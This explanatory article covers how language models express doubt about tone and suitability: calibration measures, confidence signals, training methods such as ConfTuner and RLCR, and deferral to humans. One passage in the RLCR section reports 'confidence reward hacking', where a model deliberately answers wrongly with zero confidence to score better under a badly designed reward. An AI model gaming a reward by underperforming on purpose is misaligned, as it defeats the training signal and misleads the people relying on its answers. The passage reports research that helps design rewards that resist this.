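# How language models signal doubt about tone and suitability, and when systems should defer or escalate

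## What does it mean for a model to be unsure whether a reply is appropriate?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to write by predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, draft letters, comment on pupils' essays and screen forum posts. Each of these tasks requires judging whether a text is appropriate, meaning that it suits its reader, purpose and setting. Many of these judgements are easy, but some are doubtful enough that a well-designed system should signal the doubt and perhaps leave the decision to somebody else.

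Consider a florist that uses a language model as its support assistant. A customer asks for a refund because the flowers for her father's funeral came two hours after the service. "Dad was late for everything," she adds, "so I suppose he would have approved." The refund is simple, but the reply is harder to word. The assistant has to judge how formal to be and whether joking back would be grotesque coming from the shop that caused the trouble.

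The first question is mainly about tone, the attitude a text conveys, such as warm, blunt or joking. The second is about register, the level and kind of language that a setting calls for. Linguists tie register to the situation and use "style" for a particular person's habits, a distinction that *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) adopts from corpus linguistics. Tone and register can vary independently. For example, an apology can be formal and warm or casual and cold. People who write the text in apps also separate humour from formality. UX Design Institute's *How to define your tone of voice in UX writing* presents a scheme from the Nielsen Norman Group, a usability consultancy, with one scale for funny versus serious and another for formal versus casual.

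Whether a reply is appropriate depends on its tone, register and content, and on the setting. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that what suits a comedy-writing assistant does not suit a customer-service representative. The same line about a late father could work well in a comedy script but be badly out of place in a customer-service reply.

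The florist's assistant might also be unsure of a fact, such as whether the van really came after the service, but the driver's log would settle that. The closest thing to a correct answer about whether a joke was fitting is what people judge, and they can disagree for good reasons. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls a task subjective when it has several plausible labels instead of one valid answer, but adds that such tasks still contain cases on which everyone agrees. For example, everyone would agree that the assistant shouldn't tell the customer to stop whining.

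### Three sources of doubt

The assistant may lack context about the customer. She may be joking to cope and would welcome a wry line in return, or she may be furious and using the joke as a barb. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested a language model's politeness labels against existing human labels on 135 pieces of feedback about recitals, presentations and similar events. The model identified all 31 blunt criticisms but only 1 of 14 veiled ones. The paper's explanation is that the model was given only the remarks, while the human labellers also knew each speaker's private opinion. They could tell that "It was interesting" was a veiled criticism when the speaker had privately given the performance 0 out of 3. This explanation is convincing, since a model can't recover an opinion that the words don't convey, but fourteen cases are a small sample.

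A second source of doubt is an unclear rule. The shop has no policy on humour, so even if the customer's mood were obvious, the assistant could not know what the shop's owner would allow. Larger firms often write such rules down. In its *Voice and tone* guidance, Adobe tells its writers to avoid language that is overly opinionated, funny or trendy. This helps, though writers must still decide what counts as "overly". Some norms may be impossible to write down. Leibo and colleagues separate explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. People recognise a breach of an implicit norm without being able to give a single standard for it. Whether a joke is acceptable probably depends largely on implicit norms.

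Human disagreement is a split among people about whether a text is appropriate. A hundred informed people could read the customer's history and a policy that permits gentle humour when the customer starts it, and still divide 60 to 40 over whether a particular line is gentle. More information would not settle the disagreement. Even if a model were certain of that split, the question "is this reply appropriate?" would have no single answer.

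*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws much the same division from the perspective of people who label data, based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten members of labelling teams. It distinguishes between too little information in the instructions, too little information in the item itself, and judgements that depend on the rater's values. It also lists plain mistakes and raters who are unsuited to the task. The two papers use "ambiguity" differently. Harvey and colleagues use it for unclear instructions, while Khurana and colleagues use it for missing context and call an input "polyphonic" when several views of it are valid. Khurana and colleagues give "I hate boomers" as a polyphonic example because its meaning is clear but people differ over whether boomers count as targets of hate speech.

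The division matters because missing context requires better data about the case, while an unclear rule requires a better rule. Harvey and colleagues also suggest improving the instructions for judgements that depend on values, but this can produce agreement only by telling raters whose values to apply. If the florist bans jokes about death, the assistant has a clear rule to follow, but customers will still disagree about whether the joke would have been welcome.

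All of these sources lead raters to give different answers, but some of those differences are not real disagreement. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about reasoning over toxic comments, annotators first gave identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed the items on which they had differed. After they corrected errors and set aside answers they accepted as equally right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences were subjective. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses a statistical model to separate what a rater believes the label should be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. Raw differences between raters therefore overstate human disagreement, sometimes by a lot, but the disagreement is not necessarily mostly noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) reports that when Sandri and colleagues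 sorted disagreements over offensive language in 2023 into carelessness, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, subjectivity was the dominant cause.

### How researchers turn tone into a number

To test a model's judgement of tone, researchers need human ratings to compare it with. Two older collections still do much of this work.

*A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013) introduced the Stanford politeness corpus. It contains politeness ratings for 4,353 requests between Wikipedia editors and 6,604 from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Each request is two sentences long and ends in a question. The researchers recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, accepting only US residents and testing their attention to language. Five people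 rated each request by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it to them and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". Because people use sliders differently, the researchers rescaled each rater's scores to a common average and spread, then averaged the five scores for each request.

The raters agreed well above chance overall, but their agreement was very uneven. The researchers ranked the requests by score, divided them into quarters, and counted how often all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite.

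| Quarter of requests, by mean score | Wikipedia: all five agree | Stack Exchange: all five agree |
|---|---|---|
| Least polite | 62% | 37% |
| Second | 8% | 4% |
| Third | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite | 51% | 46% |

This is partly arithmetic, since a divided panel's ratings tend to average out near the middle. The automatic classification experiments used only the top and bottom quarters of requests, which left out the ones a model ought to be unsure about. Even among the clear cases that remained, the average of three new ratings fell on the same side of the line as the original score for only 87% of the Wikipedia requests and 81% of those from Stack Exchange. A model that disagrees with the corpus's labels on one clear Wikipedia request in eight is therefore doing about as well as another small panel of people.

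The second collection, from Pavlick and Tetreault's *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication* (2016), contains 11,274 sentences from news, blogs, professional emails and the forum Yahoo Answers. Five raters scored the formality of each sentence from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), and the mean became its score. Scholars have no agreed definition of formality, so Pavlick and Tetreault gave raters only a brief description and told them to follow their instincts. Differences between raters therefore reflect both a deliberately unclear rule and human disagreement, in unknown proportions.

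Agreement depended heavily on the kind of text. The intraclass correlation for the averaged ratings, where 1 is perfect consistency, was 0.83 for emails and 0.79 for forum answers, but 0.58 for blogs and 0.39 for news. The standard also varied with the kind of text. The news sentence "He bought and bought and never stopped" scored −2.2, close to the −3.0 given to a forum post full of slang and capitals.

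Averaging hides how much raters disagreed. Five raters gave a sentence recommending peppermint tea −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, agreeing that it was neutral. Another sentence, which politely addresses a governor and then wishes somebody to hell, drew −3, −2, 0, −1 and 3. Pavlick and Tetreault call the second kind "mixed" and acknowledge that the mean merges it with the neutral kind. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) rescales both collections to run from 0 to 100, which would move these sentences' means from 0 and −0.6 to 50 and 40. It counts a model's rating as right if it falls within a chosen distance of the human mean, for instance 10 points. A model that rated both sentences 45 would be right both times, and its result would not show that one panel had used the whole scale. A reply that pairs a stiff apology with a wry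 aside about Dad could easily draw scores as spread out as those for the governor's email.

The rescaling in the Stanford corpus can also discard information. It sets every rater's average to zero, even for a rater who finds nearly everything rude, so a positive score means "politer than this rater's usual" and does not guarantee that anyone thought the request polite. The corpus therefore loses a rater's strictness, which matters if that strictness is a considered view of manners rather than just a habit of using the slider.

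Later collections keep more of the detail. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) introduced POPQUORN, whose politeness part contains 3,718 emails, some from the energy company Enron's archive and the rest rewritten versions. Each email has about 6.7 ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.43. The dataset also includes the raters' backgrounds, so others can study which groups disagree. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) reports 506 raters, selected to resemble the US population. Not all products draw on so many raters. Learning Commons, whose tool checks the tone of teachers' feedback to students, warns in documentation updated in July 2026 that its labels reflect the judgement of a small set of annotators and that "supportive" and "harsh" may read differently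 across communities.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number taken as the model's probability that its judgement is right. The model can state the number when asked, or a program can compute it from the model's word probabilities. A score can be good in two separate ways, called calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the judgements given 80% confidence should be right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right judgements above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall.

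Say the florist's assistant has judged 200 draft replies as fitting or unfitting, and a panel has settled which judgements were right.

| Confidence | Judgements | Right | Gap between confidence and accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| All | 200 | 115 | 0.175 | 0.29 |

The 0.175 is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the judgements into groups (or "bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and weights each gap by the group's share of all judgements:

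expected calibration error = (100/200 × 0.30) + (100/200 × 0.05) = 0.175

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over individual judgements, where the outcome is 1 for a right judgement and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect score is 0. At 90% confidence, a right judgement scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81, so the 40 confident mistakes account for most of this assistant's score of 0.29. A model that put 50% confidence on every judgement would do better, with a score of 0.25.

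Confidence here is also poor at separating right judgements from wrong ones. If one draws a right and a wrong judgement at random, the right one has the higher confidence only about 53% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers call this figure the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve).

Good calibration and the ability to separate right judgements from wrong ones don't always go together. The assistant is right in 57.5% of all cases, so if it attached 57.5% to every judgement, its expected calibration error would be zero but its scores would be useless for telling right judgements from wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this problem when they corrected language models' scores with standard statistical methods. Calibration error often fell from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the corrected scores bunched around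 the average success rate, an effect they call "resolution collapse". Conversely, a model that gave 99% to all its right judgements and 98% to all its wrong ones would be badly calibrated, yet a system could use those scores to separate the two perfectly.

All of these measures need someone to decide which judgements were right. For facts, that is usually harmless. For tone, the usual practice is to treat the majority view as the right answer, and *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that this makes the measure fail. In the earlier example, 60 people in 100 accept a joke. A model that reports 60% confidence that the joke is fitting describes those people exactly, and its answer matches the majority. Over many such cases, it is always counted as right but is only ever 60% confident, so its calibration error is 0.40.

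Baan and colleagues demonstrated the effect on sentence pairs that 100 people each had labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. An ideal classifier that reproduced the human split had a calibration error of 0.25. An ordinary trained model scored 0.14, which looks better, although its probabilities were much further from the human split. They propose measuring the gap for each text by adding up the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human shares, then halving the total. A model that gives the joke 90% when people split 60 to 40 is then off by 0.30. The method needs many ratings of every text, and five are too few to estimate a split reliably. Whether models detect such splits is a separate empirical question.

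### Abstaining, deferring and escalating

A confidence score is useful in practice only if the system acts differently when the score is low. The system can abstain, which means giving no judgement or no answer, as when the florist's assistant processes the refund without offering a view on whether a joke would fit. It can defer, which means leaving the decision to someone or something else, such as the customer or another model. For example, the assistant could ask the customer how she would like to be addressed. Escalating means deferring to a party with more ability or authority, usually a human reviewer or a stronger model. The assistant would be escalating if it sent the draft to the shop's owner.

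A system defers when its confidence falls below a set threshold, and its coverage is the share of cases it decides itself. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant in the table would decide 100 of the 200 cases, a coverage of 50%. It would be right in 60% of those, compared with 57.5% if it decided all 200. Deferring half the cases would improve its accuracy on the rest by only 2.5 percentage points, because its confidence scores are poor at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

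Who can help also depends on the source of the doubt. The customer knows her own mood, but only the owner can say what the shop permits. When informed people would disagree about whether a reply is appropriate, the owner still has the authority to decide what the assistant sends. That decision is a choice between defensible views, so it should not be recorded as the correct answer that the model missed.

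## How can a model's doubt be read?

A language model usually judges tone without giving a confidence score, so a system that defers when confidence falls below a threshold has to get a score another way. Developers commonly use five signals, which differ in the access and resources they require and, more importantly, in what they measure.

| Signal | What the system obtains | Access it needs | Extra cost |
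|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | How likely the model was to write the answer it wrote | Probabilities of individual tokens | Almost none |
| Self-check, or P(True) | How likely the model is to reply "True" when asked whether its answer is correct | Probabilities of individual tokens | One short call |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | Text only | A few words |
| Hedging words | An estimate of how sure the prose sounds | Text only | One call, if a model does the estimating |
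| Agreement across samples | The share of repeated answers that match or lie close together | Text only | One call per sample |

Suppose the florist's assistant rates the formality of each draft from 0 to 100 before sending it. It gives one draft a 64, and the rating counts as right if it falls within 10 points of the average human rating. The system needs an estimate of how likely the 64 is to be right.

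### Token probability

A model writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or pieces of numbers. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, then picks one. A system with access to these probabilities can multiply together the probabilities of an answer's tokens to get the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35. Wang and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which for an answer of n tokens is the nth root of the product.

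Say the assistant wrote 64 as two tokens, a "6" with probability 0.5 and a "4" with probability 0.32:

confidence = √(0.5 × 0.32) = √0.16 = 0.4

The model had a 0.16 chance of writing exactly 64, and adjusting that chance for length gives the confidence score of 0.4. Neither figure is the probability that 64 is close to the human rating. Once the model has written the "6", any second digit gives a score between 60 and 69, all within 10 points of 64. Doubt about the second digit lowers the confidence score, even though that digit hardly matters to the florist. The confidence score also depends on how the model splits numbers into tokens. A model that writes "64" as a single token, with the same 0.16 chance, would get a confidence score of 0.16 instead of 0.4.

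Token probability can also be far too high. If a model reasons in writing before it answers and the reasoning ends with "so about 64", the model is almost certain to answer 64, so that token gets a high probability even if the reasoning is wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average token probability of the answer had a calibration error of 0.36, but it separated right answers from wrong ones better than any other score in that comparison, with an AUROC of 0.72.

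Many closed models do not expose these probabilities. Wang and colleagues could compute them only for the four open models they ran themselves.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

For the second signal, the system shows the model its own judgement and asks whether it is correct. It then reads the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word and ignores everything else the model might have written:

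P(True) = p("True") / (p("True") + p("False"))

If "True" has probability 0.54 and "False" has 0.06, P(True) is 0.9.

Asking a model whether its draft is correct at least addresses correctness, which token probability does not. The wording can still be ambiguous, because "Is 64 correct?" could mean exactly right or close enough. Asking whether a joke is fitting is vaguer still, since "True" could be a verdict on the joke or a prediction that most people would accept it. The model is also checking its own draft, so whatever caused a mistake may also lead it to approve that mistake.

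Without access to token probabilities, a developer can ask the model to write P(True), its probability that an answer is correct, as a number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They then kept each answer fixed and reworded the request, once as a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A system using that threshold would defer different cases depending on the prompt's wording.

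### Stated confidence

The simplest approach is to ask the model to give its confidence as a number along with its judgement. Wang and colleagues asked models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that their score lay within the chosen tolerance of the true value. The florist needs to know this probability, and the request works with any model that returns text.

The weakness of a stated confidence is that the model generates the number like any other text, by choosing likely tokens given what comes before. This process doesn't require the model to use the probabilities behind its 64, or to estimate how much its score would vary across repeated runs. People say they are 90% sure more often than they say they are 37% sure, so a model can write "90%" because the phrase is common, even if it has made no estimate. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that stated confidence may reflect "learned rhetoric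 rather than internal uncertainty".

Stated confidence can still be informative. In the trivia test, the confidence stated with each answer had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek and 0.94 for Claude. These figures are rough because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Claude eight, but both are well above chance. This suggests that stated confidence can track correctness, but a developer has to check whether it does for the task at hand.

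Models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three open models. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and wrong answers clustered at the same few high values as right ones. If the florist's assistant behaved this way and referred only answers below 50% confidence to her, she would almost never see any.

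### Hedging words in ordinary prose

People rarely express doubt as a percentage, and a model can also put its doubt into words. Any customer can understand "I think this is probably fine", but a system has to turn the phrase into a number before comparing it with a threshold.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, point out that readers attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Instead of a single number, they therefore represent the confidence a hedged statement conveys with a Beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average perceived confidence is α/(α + β), and the sum α + β is larger when readers agree more closely. For example, the pairs (3, 1) and (30, 10) both average 75%, but readers' estimates vary much more widely with the first pair.

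Yeh and colleagues also use the method in reverse. Their system estimates how sure an answer sounds, corrects that estimate using a record of right and wrong answers, looks up phrases that convey the corrected level of confidence, and has a model rewrite the answer with them. They report calibration improvements of up to 58% on question answering. However, language models supplied the estimates of how sure each phrase sounds, and a grieving customer may take "probably" to mean more or less certainty than those estimates indicate.

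When a model judges tone, its hedging may express politeness as well as doubt. "This might come across as slightly cold" could be an uncertain judgement or a softened firm one. A polite model may hedge most when its verdict is unwelcome, however confident it is. Hedging words are probably the hardest of the five signals to interpret for this task.

### Agreement across repeated samples

A model usually picks its tokens with some randomness, so the same request can produce different answers. The system can send the request several times and measure how well the answers agree. Suppose ten attempts at rating the draft give these scores, in order:

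41, 58, 62, 63, 64, 65, 66, 67, 70, 85

Wang and colleagues slide a window along the scale to find where the scores are densest. The window is twice as wide as the tolerance, so here it covers 20 points. The densest window contains the eight scores from 58 to 70. The confidence is the share of scores inside the window, 8/10 = 0.8, and the final rating is their average, 515/8 = 64.4. The two outlying scores, 41 and 85, lower the confidence but do not affect the rating.

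For answers in words, Yeh and colleagues group the samples by meaning. If a joke is unsuitable according to seven of ten replies and fine according to the other three, the largest group's share is 0.7. This share measures agreement among one model's repeated answers and doesn't predict that 70 in 100 people would object.

Agreement measures how consistent a model's answers are. A model that misjudges what counts as formal in a condolence letter may give the same wrong score ten times and get a confidence of 1. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem with trivia questions, using three extra answers per question. All three supported the original answer in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Claude's eight.

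The result also depends on temperature, the setting that controls randomness. At zero, a model nearly always repeats itself, so near-perfect agreement means very little. The number of samples matters too. Three extra answers allow only four possible scores, so many cases will tie. Ten samples give a finer scale but take ten times as much computation as one answer.

### From self-checks to overconfidence

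Research on self-assessment in language models grew rapidly from 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Meyer and colleagues summarise that work as showing that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers through P(True). The same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to express its confidence in words. Their target for each question was the model's average accuracy on a group of similar questions, so easy and hard questions in the same group had the same target. In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that asking models tuned to follow instructions for a confidence score could work better than reading their token probabilities.

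Models are overconfident partly because of how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage of training rewards a model for giving each possible next token a probability that matches how often it occurs. Later, in preference training, people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The model then earns the most reward by putting nearly all the probability on the preferred answer, even if the evidence for it is thin. Much of this training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and adjusts according to the reward each one earns. Damani and colleagues, citing earlier studies, say that even models that start well calibrated tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's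 report on GPT-4 as part of the evidence for overconfidence in models trained this way.

Newer "reasoning models" learn from problems with checkable answers, usually with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a sound answer. Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with this reward on HotpotQA. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and its calibration error after training was 0.37. Accuracy and error add up to 1, as one would expect if the model claimed near certainty on every question. On six other sets of questions, its calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

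### ConfTuner's scoring rule

More recent methods train a model on the confidence it states. The main obstacle is that nobody knows the correct confidence for a single answer. An answer key shows only whether the answer was right.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, get around this with a version of the Brier score. The model first answers a question. At the point where it is about to write its confidence, the method reads off the probability of each possible number from 0 to 100, ignores all other tokens, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. Call the rescaled probability of the number i "qᵢ", and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The penalty is:

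penalty = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)²

Each term is the Brier score the model would get for writing that number, weighted by how likely the model was to write it. For example, suppose the model had a 70% chance of writing 90, a 20% chance of writing 60 and a 10% chance of writing 20. If its answer was wrong, the penalty is:

0.7 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.643

If the answer was right, the same calculation gives 0.103. Training adjusts the model to reduce the penalty, so after a wrong answer it shifts probability towards low numbers.

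This leads the model to state its confidence honestly because the penalties average out over many similar questions. If the model is right with probability η, the expected Brier score for stating a confidence p is (p − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term doesn't depend on p, so the expected penalty is lowest when p is as close to η as the scale allows. For questions the model gets right 60% of the time, the average penalty is 0.33 if it states 90% and 0.24 if it states 60%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty under their rule is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to its true chance of being right.

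The training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions with one answer each and took four minutes on four graphics processors. SaySelf, an earlier method, needed 100 sampled answers for each of 90,000 questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average calibration error over five sets of questions fell from 0.28 to 0.11, and the average AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. Qwen2.5-7B gained less, with calibration error falling from 0.38 to 0.29. Despite the better calibration, neither model became very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

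Li and colleagues also asked the trained Llama model to express its doubt in words, which GPT-4o then converted into percentages. The calibration error was 0.15, compared with 0.19 for the untrained model's wording, so training on numbers carried over to hedging to some extent. In another test, the trained model scored GPT-4o's answers with a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. A developer could use the trained model to get a second opinion on the answers of a closed model that cannot be retrained.

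### Reinforcement learning with a reward for honest confidence

ConfTuner adjusts the confidence a model attaches to its answers. Reinforcement learning can train the answers and the confidence together. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. With y as before and a stated confidence of q:

reward = y − (q − y)²

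Under this formula, a right answer at 90% confidence scores 0.99, and a wrong one scores −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence loses only 0.01, but a model can't do well by failing on purpose and reporting low confidence. A model that is right with probability p and reports p as its confidence scores p² on average, so its score rises as its answers become more likely to be right.

Small changes to the formula can break this guarantee. If a developer doubled the Brier penalty, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = −0.12 on average, even if it accurately reported 30% confidence. It would score 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen on practical datasets when the reward permits it.

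RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.03, from 0.37 with the ordinary reward, at almost the same accuracy. On the six other datasets, its calibration error was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.68. Wang, Luo and colleagues identify a reason such training falls short. A model learns only from the confidence levels it writes, so if it almost never writes 30%, it has little chance to learn that 30% would have earned a higher reward. After they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

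Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of ordinary training before the reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each question 50 times.
2. Each answer gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own result, counted as 1 or 0. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the right ones get 80% and the wrong ones get 30%.
3. The method picks equal numbers of answers for every target value, so that the model gets practice at writing low numbers as well as high ones.
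4. The model learns the target confidence from all the chosen answers, but learns the reasoning only from the right ones.

Reinforcement learning then starts from this model. With RLCR, the results were:

| Training | Maths: calibration error | Maths: AUROC | Other questions: calibration error | Other questions: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR alone | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

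CalibSFT improved the average calibration error and AUROC of all five reinforcement-learning methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tried across 16 sets of questions, and average accuracy rose slightly. CalibSFT followed by reinforcement learning is therefore the strongest candidate among the 2025 and 2026 methods described here, although the evidence comes from its inventors' own tests. The training used only mathematics problems, and calibration error was still 0.18 on other questions, so such a model may also be poorly calibrated when judging tone.

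Two other recent competing methods were not among the five. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has the model state a second number for its confidence in its reasoning. The reward falls if the two numbers differ after a right answer, or if confidence in the reasoning is high after a wrong one. On tasks unlike the training data, this lowered Qwen3-8B's calibration error to 0.17, from 0.22 with RLCR.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, argue that the written number is the problem. If the right confidence is 70% and a model alternates evenly between 50% and 90%, its average is correct, but it still incurs a penalty of 0.04 for the variation. Training therefore pushes the model to settle on one number for each case, and in practice these numbers cluster on a few values. Their method, CREDO, uses two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes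 the first one's share of their combined probability. P(True) uses the same calculation, but without the training that gives CREDO's result its meaning. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration in their comparison, which covered mathematics and code. However, the system again needs access to token probabilities.

Training can also change how often a model's answers agree. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a reward for right answers that agree with each other and wrong answers that differ. If the training works, a model's wrong answers agree less often, so agreement becomes better evidence that an answer is right.

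### Has anyone trained these methods on tone?

The work on ConfTuner, RLCR, CalibSFT, RL-ARC and CREDO used factual questions, reasoning problems, mathematics or code. None of it trained or tested a model on tone.

Wang and colleagues came closer with a method that trains a second, smaller model. GPT-5-nano outputs a score for a text and a confidence in that score, and the method divides the 0 to 100 scale into ten bands. If GPT-5-nano gives a 64 with 82% confidence, the band containing 64 gets 0.82 and the other nine get 0.02 each. The researchers train BERT, a small text classifier, to reproduce these shares, and use its probabilities as the confidence score. The method reduced calibration error on both politeness and formality. It doesn't change the confidence that GPT-5-nano outputs, so a system has to run BERT to benefit.

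A developer could apply ConfTuner's rule or RLCR's reward to tone by using human ratings in place of an answer key, but the choice of ratings would determine what the model's confidence measures. For the joke that 60 people in 100 accept, if the label is the majority view, "fitting" is always right, and training pushes the model towards 100% confidence that the majority accepts the joke. If each training example instead uses the view of one person drawn at random, "fitting" is right 60% of the time, and training pushes the model towards 60%, the share of people who accept the joke.

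## Is a model's confidence about tone reliable?

The evidence so far suggests that a model's confidence about tone is usually unreliable. The most direct test is the May 2026 audit by Wang and colleagues, which compared language models' confidence with human ratings on 14 qualities of text, or "constructs". These include politeness, formality and offensiveness, as well as qualities less related to tone, such as how funny an edited headline is or how strong an argument is.

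The researchers drew up to 1,000 texts from each of nine existing collections and gave them to eight models. They accessed four through online services (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Flash) and ran four smaller open models themselves. Each model rated every text from 0 to 100. A rating again counted as right if it fell within a set tolerance of the human rating. The table gives the lowest and highest model averages for each signal.

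| Signal | Models | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.34 to 0.54 | 0.35 to 0.51 |
| Agreement across samples | 8 | 0.43 to 0.65 | 0.38 to 0.65 |
| Self-check, or P(True) | 4 | 0.36 to 0.69 | 0.32 to 0.67 |
| Token probability | 4 | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.26 |

Most of these calibration errors are large. When the researchers compared two signals on the same smaller sets of texts, agreement across samples, which takes the most computation of any signal, had a higher calibration error than stated confidence for seven of the eight models.

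When token probability was used as the measure of confidence, only one of the four models beat the Brier score of 0.25 that 50% confidence in every rating would earn, and it scored 0.229. Token probability still looks like the best measure, but its lower calibration error is probably a coincidence. A model seldom gives a high probability to one exact number out of a hundred, and these models' ratings were usually wrong, so confidence and accuracy were close because both were low.

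### Good judgement without good confidence

Of the eight models, GPT-5-mini came closest to ordering the texts as people did, but four of the others had a lower calibration error for stated confidence. Its results on four constructs show how much a model's performance on these two measures can differ. A rank correlation of 1 means the model and the human raters put the texts in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

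| Construct | Calibration error | Brier score | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.690 | 0.592 | 0.423 |
| Formality | 0.431 | 0.418 | 0.746 |
| Offensiveness | 0.077 | 0.167 | 0.670 |
| Hate speech | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.627 |

GPT-5-mini ranked texts most accurately by formality, but its confidence was most reliable on offensiveness. It ranked texts about equally well by offensiveness and by hate speech, yet its calibration error was ten times as high on hate speech. A developer who tested the model only on offensive comments would not have known that its confidence was much less reliable when screening for hate speech, even though the two tasks are closely related. A good result for one model also may not hold for another. Qwen3.5-Flash ranked the offensive texts nearly as well as GPT-5-mini, with a correlation of 0.617, but its calibration error on them was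 0.532.

A model can rank drafts much as people do and still have unreliable confidence, because rank correlation ignores where on the scale the ratings fall. Suppose the florist's assistant rates every draft 15 points more polite than people do. It ranks the drafts in the same order as people do, so its correlation is 1, but none of its ratings falls within 10 points of the human average. If its stated confidence is 80% each time, its calibration error is 0.80.

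The scale may be part of the problem with the politeness ratings. The human scores are the Stanford corpus's rescaled ratings, but the instructions defined only the endpoints, with 0 as extremely impolite and 100 as extremely polite, and didn't specify which number an ordinary request should get. That would explain many wrong ratings, but it doesn't justify high confidence in them. Without that information, a model's stated chance of landing within 10 points should be low.

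Calibration error also doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it counts both the same way. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as significantly underconfident on formality, but they base this on a graph, because the errors in their tables have no sign. The trivia test by Meyer and colleagues is a clearer case. When they asked DeepSeek Flash for the probability that its answers were correct, it gave 78% on average, but 91% were correct. A developer who assumed that all models are overconfident and cut every score by 20 points would have made this model's calibration worse.

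### Keeping only the confident judgements

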